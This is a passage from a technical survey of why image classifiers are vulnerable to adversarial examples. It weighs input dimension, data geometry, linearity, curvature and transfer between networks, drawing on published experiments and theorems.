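Tanay and Griffin also used the half-noise pictures from their work on boundary tilting to show that a linear classifier with many inputs need not have adversarial examples. The trained classifier ignores the noise and gives weights near 1 to the 5,000 pixels in the right half, which is either black or white. Black pictures therefore score about 0, white ones score about 5,000, and the boundary is at 2,500. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to change every pixel on the right by 0.5, whatever the size of the picture. This turns the right half mid-grey, so a person would not know which class to choose either.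 Tanay and Griffin admitted that the task is very artificial, but argued that the linearity hypothesis does not predict which classes of images will be safe.

### Copied pixels and new evidence

Enlarging the digits tests only one way of adding dimensions. Interpolation computes each new pixel from its neighbours, so apart from the added noise, the large images contain no information that the small ones lack. A simple model from neither side of the dispute shows how much the way of adding dimensions matters.

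Suppose there are two equally common classes, and each image has *n* pixels. Every pixel has an average value of +*a* in one class and −*a* in the other, plus its own independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best possible classifier adds up the pixels and answers with the sign of the total. The total averages *na* in the positive class and has a standard deviation of √*n*, so

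accuracy = Φ(*a*√*n*)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. An accuracy of 97.7% requires *a*√*n* = 2, or *a* = 2/√*n*. An attacker who lowers every pixel by *a* cancels the evidence in a typical positive image, so *a* is also the change needed per pixel.

| Pixels | What the extra pixels contain | Accuracy | Change needed per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 | (starting point) | 97.7% | 0.071 |
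| 40,000 | copies of the first 784 | 97.7% | 0.071 |
| 40,000 | independent evidence, as strong per pixel as before | almost 100% | 0.071 |
| 40,000 | independent evidence, weak enough to keep the accuracy the same | 97.7% | 0.010 |

Tanay and Griffin are right when the extra pixels are copies, which raise the score and the shift from the attack by the same factor. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy are right when each pixel adds a little independent evidence and the task stays equally hard. That case doesn't meet Tanay and Griffin's condition that the pixel distributions stay the same, because the difference between the classes at each pixel is seven times smaller in the larger image. The attack has an L2 norm of 2 at either size, while the norm of the image noise grows from 28 to 200.

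The last row also shows that the two sides disagree about what counts as an adversarial example. Reflecting the positive class across this boundary gives exactly the negative class, so the deviation angle is zero and the classifier meets Tanay and Griffin's strict condition for having no adversarial examples. Yet the reflection changes a typical image by only 0.02 per pixel. The noise is 50 times as large as that change, and a person would see no difference.

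### Random weights and the number of inputs

The model above uses the best possible weights. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, asked instead what happens with the weights that networks actually start from, and assumed nothing about the images. Engineers usually draw the starting weights of a unit with *d* inputs at random, with a variance proportional to 1/*d*, so that signals neither grow nor die out from layer to layer. The average weight then has a size of about 1/√*d*. If an attacker changes every input by *ε*, the output shifts by about

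*ε* × *d* × 1/√*d* = *ε*√*d*

Under the original dot-product argument, the shift would grow in proportion to *d*, because that argument does not account for the shrinking of the weights. The shift would stay constant only if the weights shrank as 1/*d*.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the √*d* rule holds for nearly any ReLU network of any depth without residual connections (links that skip layers). The proof covers only untrained networks, so they tested trained ones by experiment. They enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying adjacent pixels, and trained convolutional networks with similar structures and equal numbers of parameters at each size. Accuracy on unaltered images was the same at every size. The sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries still grew as √*d* after ordinary training, and the networks became easier to fool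 as image size increased.

These extra pixels are pure copies, so by the reasoning above they should have made no difference. They probably did because of how a network divides its weight among the copies. Suppose a pixel with weight 0.5 becomes two identical pixels with weights 0.9 and −0.4. Every real image has the same value in both copies, so the network responds to real images exactly as before. But an attacker can brighten one copy and darken the other, which shifts the score by 1.3 per unit of change, compared with at most 0.5 before. The difference between two copies is a direction in which the data never vary, so this is a case of boundary tilting. Ordinary training does not correct the leftover random weights along such directions.

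A penalty on large weights does correct them. Among pairs of weights that add up to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have the smallest sum of squares, and they give an attacker no advantage from the copying. Galloway, Golubeva, Tanay and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, tested such a penalty, called weight decay, on enlarged MNIST digits. With a linear classifier, weight decay kept accuracy under attack within about 4% of its original level as image width grew from 28 to 112 pixels.

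They then tried a ReLU network with two hidden layers, with and without batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's inputs to a fixed mean and spread across each batch of images. The table gives accuracy when an attacker can change each pixel by a tenth of the pixels' standard deviation.

| Image width | No weight decay | No weight decay, batch normalisation | Weight decay | Weight decay, batch normalisation |
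|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | not given | not given |
| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Without weight decay, larger images were easier to attack, and batch normalisation made the networks much more vulnerable at every image size. With weight decay and no batch normalisation, image size made no difference to vulnerability, though accuracy on unaltered digits was roughly one point lower. Galloway and colleagues argued that batch normalisation had confounded the earlier experiments, and concluded that vulnerability has no inherent relationship with input dimension. Their evidence supports that conclusion for enlarged digits, whose extra pixels carry no new information.

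Adversarial training had a similar effect on the enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs. As Simon-Gabriel and colleagues made the training attacks stronger, the networks' vulnerability depended less on image size, and finally not at all, though by then accuracy had begun to fall. At all four sizes the networks could reach about the same combinations of accuracy and robustness.

### Spheres and cubes

Another line of work attributes adversarial examples to the space that the data occupy, and aims to show that no classifier could be robust there. It relies on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional shapes, nearly all the volume or surface lies close to any set that fills half the shape. On an ordinary sphere of radius 1, extending a hemisphere by a band 0.1 wide increases its share of the surface from 50% to 55%. On a sphere of the same radius in 784 dimensions, the same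 band increases it to about 99.7%.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, designed a task with this geometry, in which the data are spread evenly over two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point is on. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then attacked it while keeping each point on its own sphere, so that the correct label could not change. The nearest errors they found were on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

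They proved that if a model misclassifies a share *μ* of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − *μ*) / √*n*

whatever kind of model it is. With an error rate of 1%, this is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. Three quite different networks came close to the limit, so none of them had arranged its errors much worse than necessary.

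However, the theorem links vulnerability to errors, and high dimension alone does not cause errors. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network whose hidden units square their inputs, which suits the task. With unlimited training points, it learned a perfect boundary and had no adversarial examples in the same 500 dimensions. With only a million points, the boundary was warped along most of its axes, and adversarial examples appeared even though random testing still found no errors.

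The result also assumes that data spread equally in every direction, but MNIST digits vary much more in some directions than in others. Gilmer and colleagues cut off the far end of the direction in which the digits vary most, which gave them a region that contains 1% of the digits but is an average of 6.59 away from the digits. A convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors only 1.3 away. The geometry of MNIST would therefore allow a classifier with a similar error rate to have its errors about five times further away.

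Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the requirement that the classifier make errors and worked with the cube that contains all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. They assumed that no class is too concentrated. Let *U* be the highest density that a class reaches anywhere in the cube, where a perfectly even spread has *U* = 1. If the classifier assigns at most half of the cube to that class, a random member of the class is either misclassified already or within an L2 distance *ε* of a misclassified point, with probability at least

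1 − *U* exp(−*πε*²) / (2*πε*)

For an evenly spread class and an *ε* of 1, this is 99.3% in any number of dimensions. A perturbation of length 1 typically changes each pixel by 0.036 in an MNIST digit and by 0.002 in a large colour photograph, so higher dimension does make attacks easier here, at the same 1/√*n* rate as in the last row of the Gaussian model.

But images from an evenly spread class are pure static. Suppose instead that every pixel in a class stays within an interval half as wide as its full range. Then *U* is at least 2ⁿ, and for 784 pixels the formula gives no guarantee until *ε* reaches about 13, more than four times the distance between the closest 4 and 9 in MNIST. The *ε* at which the guarantee begins grows as √*n*, so it is the same change per pixel at every image size.

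Shafahi and colleagues knew of this weakness and examined it with a "big MNIST", in which a *b* by *b* block of identical pixels replaces each original pixel. They proved that the limit on robustness for all classifiers, measured in L2 norm, is exactly *b* times as large for the enlarged digits. Half of the proof is that any classifier for small digits can handle large ones by first averaging each block, which shrinks the length of a perturbation by a factor of at least *b*.

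Shafahi and colleagues' experiments agreed with the theorem only after adversarial training, when doubling the width of the digits doubled the perturbation the networks could withstand. After ordinary training, the networks for larger digits were much easier to fool, which they attributed to weak training. They also compared two tasks of almost equal dimension, MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 (3,136 values) and CIFAR-10 photographs (3,072 values). Both have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable with either kind of training. They attributed this to the complexity of the images, since photographs vary in many more ways than enlarged digits.

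*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (2018) describes a related theorem by Fawzi and others, which assumes that a smooth function generates each image from a vector of *d* Gaussian random numbers. The vector has a Euclidean length of about √*d*, yet no classifier is robust to changes to it of a small fixed length. If the function is smooth enough, the image also changes only slightly. The same paper cites people as evidence that adversarial vulnerability is not inevitable, since they seem to classify images robustly while making few errors.

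### Eleven pixels out of 784

In *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) assumed nothing about how images are distributed, and measured a perturbation by the number of pixels it changes instead of its length. They objected that concentration arguments need each class to fill a large share of the space. Natural images might occupy a tiny part of the region that a network assigns to their class, far from any boundary, in which case the arguments would not apply to them.

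Their own argument relies on counting equations. A network with *m* classes turns an image into *m* logits. If the network is linear and an attacker may change only *m* pixels, finding pixel values that produce any desired list of logits means solving *m* equations with *m* unknowns, which almost always have a solution. A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so the attacker draws a path from the current logits to the desired ones and follows it one linear piece at a time, always changing the same *m* pixels. One extra pixel gives enough freedom to get past places where the path would otherwise be blocked.

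MNIST has ten classes, so changing 11 pixels should be enough to make a network classify a digit as any other. Shamir and colleagues tested this on a small network with 95.72% accuracy. By changing the 11 pixels that vary most across the training digits, they made the network classify a 7 as any of the other nine digits, with logits matching those of a real example. They found no solution with 10 pixels.

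The number of pixels needed depends on the number of classes, so those pixels become a smaller share of the image as resolution rises. However, the proof lets a pixel take any value, including values much darker than black or brighter than white. Changing 11 pixels by enormous amounts is a large change in both L2 and max norm, so this result does not explain how changes too faint to see can fool a network.

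### Photographs at several resolutions

Real photographs lie somewhere between the extremes of copied pixels and evenly filled cubes. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, shrank high-resolution images to a series of smaller sizes, which changed the number of pixels but kept the content the same. As resolution rose, each class occupied an exponentially smaller share of the space. The assumptions of the cube theorem therefore fail for these images, and a robust classifier may exist. Pal and colleagues had already proved that this decrease in each class's share is necessary for robustness but not sufficient.

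Attacks still became easier as resolution increased. The smallest distortion needed to reach a fixed success rate fell steadily across a range of architectures, including some designed for robustness. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues left open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

A classifier for small photographs can also classify larger versions of them by first averaging blocks of pixels to shrink them. If no pixel of the large photograph changes by more than *δ*, no block average does either. So for any accuracy achievable on the small images, the best possible classifier for the large ones can withstand at least as large a change per pixel. Higher resolution can therefore make a classifier more fragile only if the classifier uses the new pixels badly, or relies on faint detail in them to gain accuracy that the small images could not provide.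 This argument does not apply to the 784-pixel and 40,000-pixel tasks with weak evidence in the Gaussian model, because they are different tasks, not two resolutions of the same picture.

To tell these apart, researchers would need to measure how the useful signal grows with resolution. They could compare real photographs at 256 by 256 pixels with copies shrunk to 32 by 32 and enlarged back by repeating pixels. Both sets have the same number of dimensions, so any difference must come from the fine detail. The networks would need enough regularisation to remove leftover random weights, and the comparison should hold accuracy fixed. If the real photographs needed a smaller change per pixel to be misclassified, the detail would be acting as weak independent evidence, as in the linearity hypothesis.

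Simon-Gabriel and colleagues came close to this test. They merged similar ImageNet classes into 12, collected about 80,000 photographs at 256 by 256 pixels, and shrank them to smaller sizes. After ordinary training, vulnerability grew with image size much as it had for the enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures. With adversarial training, the networks were more accurate and less vulnerable on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. The fine detail in the full-size photographs therefore contained some signal that a network could use without becoming easier to fool. But the attacks in their experiments on image size were tiny, at 0.08% of the pixel range, so the result may not hold for larger perturbations.

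## Do networks behave linearly near real images?

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured the gradient of the loss at the image itself. That slope predicts what a perturbation will do only if it stays about the same while the image moves. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy assumed something like this when they called networks too linear, but their phrase combines three claims:

- The score changes at a nearly constant rate along the path from an image to its attacked version.
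- The rate is so large that a small move changes the label.
- The straight shape of the score causes the errors, so a more curved score would resist attack better.

A score can be straight but so shallow that no small perturbation changes the label, or steep but winding. For an image *x* and a perturbation *δ*, we can write the score as

*f*(*x* + *δ*) = *f*(*x*) + *g*·*δ* + *r*(*δ*)

where *g* is the gradient of the score at *x* and *r* is whatever the straight-line prediction misses. The dot-product argument needs *g*·*δ* to be large and *r* to be small beside it. A large *r* doesn't protect the image, because it can push the score towards the wrong class as easily as away from it, and the attacker chooses the direction.

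### Counting the pieces between an image and its attacked copy

A linear region of a ReLU network ends where the input to some unit passes through zero and the unit switches on or off. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that finds every such point on a straight line between two inputs. If a unit's input is *q* at one end and *r* at the other, with opposite signs, it reaches zero a fraction −*q*/(*r* − *q*) of the way along. Between these points the layer's output also changes linearly, so the algorithm can repeat the calculation on each segment for the next layer.

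Their worked example is a tiny network that scores loan applicants by age and income. They follow the line from a 20-year-old with an income of $30,000 to a 30-year-old with an income of $50,000. One unit switches on a third of the way along and another switches off after two thirds, so the network's output along the line has three linear pieces. On the line from an all-black picture to a CIFAR-10 photograph, three convolutional networks had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,000 pieces.

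Sotoudeh and Thakur then examined the much shorter line from a test image to its copy after a fast gradient sign attack. The line crossed many regions, whereas it would have stayed within one if the network were exactly linear over that distance. For ordinarily trained networks, it typically crossed 1.36 times as many regions as a line of the same length in a random direction, though for about a quarter of images the ratio was 0.99 or less. Sotoudeh and Thakur concluded that they had falsified the basic assumption of the linearity hypothesis.

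The number of regions shows that the networks are not exactly linear, but the hypothesis doesn't require exact linearity. A circle drawn with a thousand short line segments has a thousand corners, but its direction hardly changes over a small part of it. Sotoudeh and Thakur's data hint at something similar on long lines. They could usually estimate the average gradient between the black picture and the photograph to within 5% from roughly 90 to 220 samples, far fewer than the number of linear pieces.

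They recognised that the hypothesis needs only a reasonably constant gradient, so they also tested for that. They compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient in each piece on the way to the attacked copy, weighting each piece by its length. The average difference was more than 250%. This is stronger evidence than the count because it suggests that the gradient at the image is a poor estimate of the gradient further along.

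Even so, a perfectly linear classifier could produce a difference that large if the gradients are those of the loss, which the fast gradient sign method uses. With two classes, the gradient of the loss is, up to sign, the gradient of the score multiplied by the probability of the wrong class. As an image that the classifier gets right with 99% confidence moves to the boundary, that probability rises from 1% to 50%. The gradient of the loss becomes 50 times as long, although the score changes linearly and the gradient's direction stays the same.

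### One step against twenty

Comparing one-step and many-step attacks avoids this problem, because the fast gradient sign method ignores the gradient's length. Extra steps help an attacker only if the gradient's signs change along the path, so the gap between the two kinds of attack measures how much the gradient changes direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) made this comparison in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, using a ResNet-18, a residual network, on CIFAR-10. They tested it after ordinary training, when it classified about 95% of unaltered images correctly, and again after brief further training on adversarial examples in which no pixel value could change by more than 4 on the scale from 0 to 255.

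| Network | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, 7 steps | Accuracy, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After further training on adversarial examples | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

One step was enough to fool the ordinary network on about 60% of the images it had classified correctly. For these images, the gradient at the starting point gave a direction that worked for the full step. The other 40% or so also had adversarial examples within the allowed range of changes, but the attacker had to change direction along the way to find them. So the ordinary network was linear enough for the one-step attack to work on most images, but far from linear over the full range.

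After the further training, extra steps gained the attacker only about 4 points. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called it somewhat paradoxical that the more robust network is also easier to attack, in the sense that a simple attack does almost as well as an elaborate one. The result is hard to reconcile with the claim that linearity causes the errors, since the network with the more linear response made fewer of them.

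### Networks with random weights

Theorists have made the most progress with networks whose weights are still random, as they are before training. Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, studied the score

*f*(*x*) = (1/√*k*) Σₗ *aₗ* *ψ*(*wₗ*·*x*)

for a network with *k* hidden units. Each weight vector *wₗ* has a random direction and a length of about 1, each *aₗ* is +1 or −1 at random, and *ψ* is the unit's fixed curve, such as the ReLU. The sign of the score gives the class. The input has length √*d*, which is 28 for 784 pixels.

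Since the *aₗ* have random signs, most of the sum cancels. With ReLU units, the score is typically about 0.7 in size, and the gradient's length is also about 0.7. If the slope stays constant, a step of length 1 along the gradient is typically enough to bring the score to zero, and a step of length 2 is enough in about 95% of cases. These steps are 4% to 7% of the input's length, and the percentage shrinks as 1/√*d*.

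The slope stays nearly constant over such short steps. Bubeck and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the gradient barely changes within any distance much smaller than √*d*, so a single gradient step changes the sign of the score. For ReLU units, the proof requires the network to be wider than the input, but not exponentially wide. They called the result a theoretical confirmation of the 2014 linearity hypothesis.

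A rough calculation shows how a network can have many linear regions and still behave almost linearly. In a network with 784 inputs and *k* = 100,000 hidden ReLU units, a step of length 1 turns about 1.1% of the units on or off, so the path crosses about 1,100 boundaries between regions. Each switch changes the gradient by a vector of length 1/√*k*. These vectors have random signs and directions, so they add up to only about 0.11, or 15% of the gradient's length, and the output stays almost linear along the path.

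Bubeck and colleagues checked the prediction with random inputs. A step along the gradient changed the output's sign for every input once *d* and *k* were both above about 50. Networks with up to six hidden layers behaved the same way, though deeper ones had to be larger before the attack always worked. They also noted that for ReLU networks of this kind, a single direction, the sum of all the *aₗwₗ*, works for every input.

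An earlier theorem shows that a steep slope is enough for adversarial examples to exist, even if its direction changes. Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, considered random ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. They proved that the gradient's length stays above a fixed value everywhere within a certain distance of a typical input. Only a few of the units that are firmly on can switch off over that distance, and the rest keep the slope steep. An attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps therefore changes the score steadily until its sign flips, however much the gradient turns along the way. The gradient has to be nearly constant only if the attacker wants to flip the sign in one step.

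Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the near-linear result to networks with any fixed number of layers, without requiring the layers to get narrower. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary. If depth grows fast enough with the input dimension, a random network computes an almost constant function, so an attacker can barely change its output.

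The theorem applies only to networks too wide for anyone to build. For *ℓ* hidden layers, the proof assumes that even the narrowest layer has at least about (*Cℓ* log *D*)^(240*ℓ*) units, where *D* is the width of the widest layer and *C* is an unspecified constant. With one hidden layer and *C* = 1, the smallest width that satisfies this is a number with several hundred digits. The experiments of Bubeck and colleagues suggest that the effect appears in far smaller networks.

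Training also changes the weights, and Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks remain nearly linear. The later theorems by Melamed and colleagues and in *Feature Averaging* cover trained networks, but only in restricted settings.

Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers, with 100 neurons in each hidden layer, to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, after scaling every image to a length of 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example only a few units away, the scale the theory predicts for random weights. Their attack took many steps, so the experiment is evidence that the slope in trained networks is steep, but not that it is constant.

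### Robust networks have less curvature

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied how adversarial training changes the shape of the loss, using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its eigenvalues give the curvature in a set of perpendicular directions, 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. In a ReLU network the second derivatives of the logits are zero within each linear region, so an ordinary Hessian would miss the bending between regions. They therefore estimated the curvature by comparing gradients at points a short distance apart.

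On average over 100 test images, the ordinary network's loss curved strongly in a few directions and little in the rest. After further training on adversarial examples, the curvature in those few directions was much smaller. Cross-sections of the decision boundary also looked flatter, and the boundary was farther from the images.

They then worked out how slope and curvature combine. Suppose that the loss must rise by *c* before the label changes, that its gradient has length *s*, and that its greatest curvature is *ν*. If the loss is quadratic near the image and the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature, the distance to the boundary is

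(*s*/*ν*) × ( √(1 + 2*νc*/*s*²) − 1 )

When the two directions differ, this expression is a lower limit on the distance. With *c* = 1, it gives:

| Slope | Greatest curvature | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

Adding a curvature of 4 helps the attacker as much as doubling the slope. The loss starts to rise at the same rate as before but accelerates, so the attacker reaches the boundary sooner. In the CIFAR-10 network, the gradient pointed partly along the direction of greatest curvature. The cosine of the angle between them was 0.43 after ordinary training and 0.90 after the adversarial training, compared with about 0.02 for two random directions.

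Lower curvature could still have been a side effect of adversarial training, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried reducing it directly. Their penalty, called CURE, is the squared change in the gradient over a short step in the direction of the gradient's signs. Adding it to the loss during 20 further passes through the data raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 20-step attack from 0% to 36.3%, without any training on adversarial examples. Full adversarial training reached 43.7%, but the CURE result shows that reducing curvature increases robustness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that linearity helps robustness, contrary to what Goodfellow and his co-authors had argued.

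Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measured the departure from linearity over the whole range of allowed perturbations. Their measure, *γ*, is the largest error that the straight-line prediction makes anywhere in that range:

*γ* = max over *δ* of | loss(*x* + *δ*) − loss(*x*) − *g*·*δ* |

Here *g* is the gradient of the loss. The loss can therefore change by at most |*g*·*δ*| + *γ*, where the first term accounts for the slope and the second for the curvature.

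They computed *γ* for large residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 adversarial examples of different strengths, which changed each pixel value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale. *γ* was around 10 when the training attack took one or two steps and around 0.1 when it took four or more. For comparison, a loss of 10 means the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.005%. Under a strong attack, the networks with the large *γ* had 0% accuracy and the others had about 46%.

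The networks trained on weak attacks are the clearest evidence against the claim that linearity causes the errors. Their loss curved so sharply near the data that it produced the gradient masking that *Ensemble Adversarial Training* had described, and a stronger attack still fooled them on every image. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) penalises nearly the same error in the linear approximation to prevent this collapse in training on weak attacks.

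### A straight loss has to be shallow

These results concern the loss, whereas the dot-product argument of 2014 concerns the scores. The difference matters because the loss can never be negative.

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 90%, so its loss is 0.105. Suppose also that *γ* is 0.1, so the loss predicted from the gradient is off by at most 0.1 anywhere in the allowed range. If the predicted loss rose by 0.3 for some perturbation, it would fall by 0.3 for the opposite one, to about −0.2. Even with an error of 0.1, the true loss would then be negative, which is impossible. The predicted rise can therefore be at most 0.105 + 0.1 = 0.205 in any direction. Adding the possible error of 0.1 gives a loss of at most 0.41 anywhere in the allowed range, so the correct class keeps a probability of at least 66% and the label cannot change.

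A loss that is nearly straight around a confidently correct image must therefore be nearly flat as well. Qin and colleagues proved a related bound in a different way, and tested it by training a network with a penalty on *γ* but not on the slope. The network reached 44.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under their strongest attack. On ImageNet, penalising the slope as well worked better.

The reverse happens when the score is linear but steep. Suppose a two-class linear classifier gives an image a score of 4.6, or 99% confidence, and an attack moves the score to −4.6. The score changes at a constant rate, but the loss does not. The gradient of the loss at the image predicts a final loss of about 0.1, while the actual loss is 4.6. By the measure of Qin and colleagues, this classifier is about as far from linear as a network can be without extreme confidence in its mistakes, even though the linearity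 hypothesis began with linear classifiers.

So the low curvature of robust networks' losses partly reflects less steep scores, and doesn't by itself show that the scores are straighter. There is less evidence on the scores themselves, but it also suggests that they are straighter. The cross-sections of the decision boundary, which do not depend on the choice of loss, were flatter after adversarial training. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the same change in the input crossed up to five times fewer linear regions in robustly trained networks, though fewer regions need not mean a straighter path.

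Later work tries to separate curvature from slope. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) divides the size of the Hessian by the size of the gradient. This normalised curvature is zero for a linear score, however steep, and doubling every score leaves it unchanged. The paper proves limits on robustness in terms of this ratio. One design in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) controls both slope and curvature. No layer can enlarge a change in its input, which caps the slope of the whole network. The sum of the layers' curvature limits is then a limit on the network's curvature, and training can penalise that sum.

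The claim that the rate of change is large holds up best of the three in "too linear". A steep slope gives small perturbations a large effect, and curvature usually makes the damage worse. The nearly constant rate explains why one attack step often suffices, but a network can lose this constancy and stay just as vulnerable. Goodfellow's RBF networks are consistent with this because their curvature flattens the slope, which most kinds of curvature do not do.

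### Linearity against other causes

*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* tested linearity alongside other proposed causes in controlled experiments. To test linearity, Li, Fan and colleagues trained small MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay and attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The networks' accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as the attack grew stronger, so the team could not conclude that linearity caused the loss of accuracy. The confidence curves were well separated, and the team linked linearity to high confidence in wrong answers.

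However, weight decay makes the weights smaller, and a ReLU network is piecewise linear whatever the size of its weights. The experiment mainly varied how steep the networks were, so it provides little evidence about whether their linearity matters.

Another experiment did change the shape, by replacing the last layer with units much like those of an RBF network and giving each class a separate probability. Accuracy under attack settled clearly higher than with an ordinary last layer, and confidence fell as the attack grew. But the experiment changed the units and the probabilities at the same time, and it tested only the one-step attack, which the team had chosen because it was weak. The networks that Qin and colleagues trained on weak attacks show how misleading such a test can be.

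The number of classes and the distances between them had clearer effects. Networks that had to distinguish more MNIST digits were easier to fool, even when the total number of training images stayed the same. To test distances, the team trained the same architecture, a ResNet-50, on three tasks with 11 classes each:

- In the "band" task, every image was random static, and each class used its own range of brightness.
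- In the "content" task, the classes were 11 ordinary ImageNet categories.
- In the "style" task, the classes were different photo-editing styles applied to the same pictures.

The band classes were far apart relative to the variation within each class, and the style classes were close together. Robustness followed the same order, highest on the band task and lowest on the style task. When the team made the brightness ranges overlap, robustness on the band task fell. They concluded that geometric factors "tend to be more direct causes", while properties of the model such as linearity mainly make the mistakes more confident.

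The band task also shows that a linear classifier can be robust. An image's average brightness, which is a weighted sum of its pixels, is enough to identify its class. Neighbouring classes differ by 24 brightness steps on average, so an attacker has to shift every pixel by about 12 steps to reach the boundary. In the style task, two images of different classes can show the same scene with only slight differences in colour and contrast. Any score that separates them, linear or not, has to change by the full gap between the classes over that short distance, so it must be steep there.

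## Why do different networks make the same mistakes?

If the spacing between classes helps determine how easily a classifier is fooled, two networks that learn the same task should share some weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues observed this in 2013, when they found that adversarial examples made for one network can also fool another. This is the hardest of their results to reconcile with the low-probability pockets explanation.

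### Transfer between halves of MNIST

The evidence comes from three sigmoid networks that Szegedy and colleagues trained on halves of the MNIST training digits. Networks A and B learned from the first half and C from the second. A and C had two hidden layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. For each network, the researchers searched for the smallest changes that made it misclassify the test digits, then gave the altered digits to the other two networks. They also tested the same changes scaled up to a distortion of 0.1, which made them 60% to 70% larger.

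| Test digits | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered to fool A | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Altered to fool B | 6.25% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Altered to fool C | 8.2% | 8.2% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise, 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Altered to fool A, stretched to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Altered to fool B, stretched to 0.1 | 96% | 100% | 22% |
| Altered to fool C, stretched to 0.1 | 27% | 50% | 100% |
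| Gaussian noise, 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

Before stretching, transfer was modest, with one exception. A's altered digits fooled B 26.2% of the time, but B's fooled A only 6.25% of the time. Between networks trained on different halves, the rates were 5.1% to 8.2%, compared with 2% to 3% for noise of the same size. Stretching raised the rates to 96% and 98% between A and B, and to between 22% and 50% across the two halves, while the larger noise still caused hardly any errors.

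### Why stretching counts against pockets

In measurements, changes designed to fool network A also fool network B well above the rate for random noise of the same length. This would not happen if B's errors near a digit lay in tiny pockets whose locations depended on accidents of B's own training. If such pockets filled 0.5% of the space around the digit, a change designed for A would land in one about 0.5% of the time, no more often than the noise would.

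When the adversarial changes were stretched by 60%, the transfer rate rose from 26.2% to 98% between A and B and from 5.9% to 43% between A and C. Small pockets make this rise hard to explain, even if the training data put them in the same places in every network. Szegedy and colleagues did suspect that the structure of the blind spots had some non-obvious connection to the data. But a change that had just carried a digit into a small shared pocket would carry it out again when stretched, so the transfer rate should have fallen.

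Two nearly flat boundaries would behave as the table shows. Suppose the boundaries of A and B are equally far from a digit, at a distance *D*, but face in slightly different directions, with an angle *θ* between them. A's shortest attack has length *D*. Along the same line, the attacker reaches B's boundary only after travelling

*D* / cos *θ*

so the shortest attack on A always stops short of B's boundary unless the two boundaries coincide. If the attacker goes 1.6 times as far, the digit crosses B's boundary at any angle up to about 51 degrees. Two random directions in 784 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so the two boundaries would still have to be far more alike than chance would make them. The many perpendicular directions that Tramèr and colleagues later counted around each digit make it likelier still that two networks share some of them.

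### A linear classifier behind every network

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that adversarial examples often transfer between networks, and that this counts against pockets and for the linearity hypothesis. On their account, a perturbation only has to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the network's loss, so many perturbations will fool several networks at once.

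This explains why two networks both make a mistake, but not why they often choose the same wrong class. To explain this agreement, Goodfellow and his co-authors proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training data would produce. A linear classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, because otherwise it would not generalise. If deep networks approximate this classifier, they make the same errors.

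"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested the linearity hypothesis by making adversarial digits against a deep maxout network and giving them to a shallow softmax classifier and a shallow RBF network.

| Classifier given the digits | Gave the maxout network's wrong digit, out of all its mistakes | Gave the same wrong digit, when both were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 54.6% | 84.6% |
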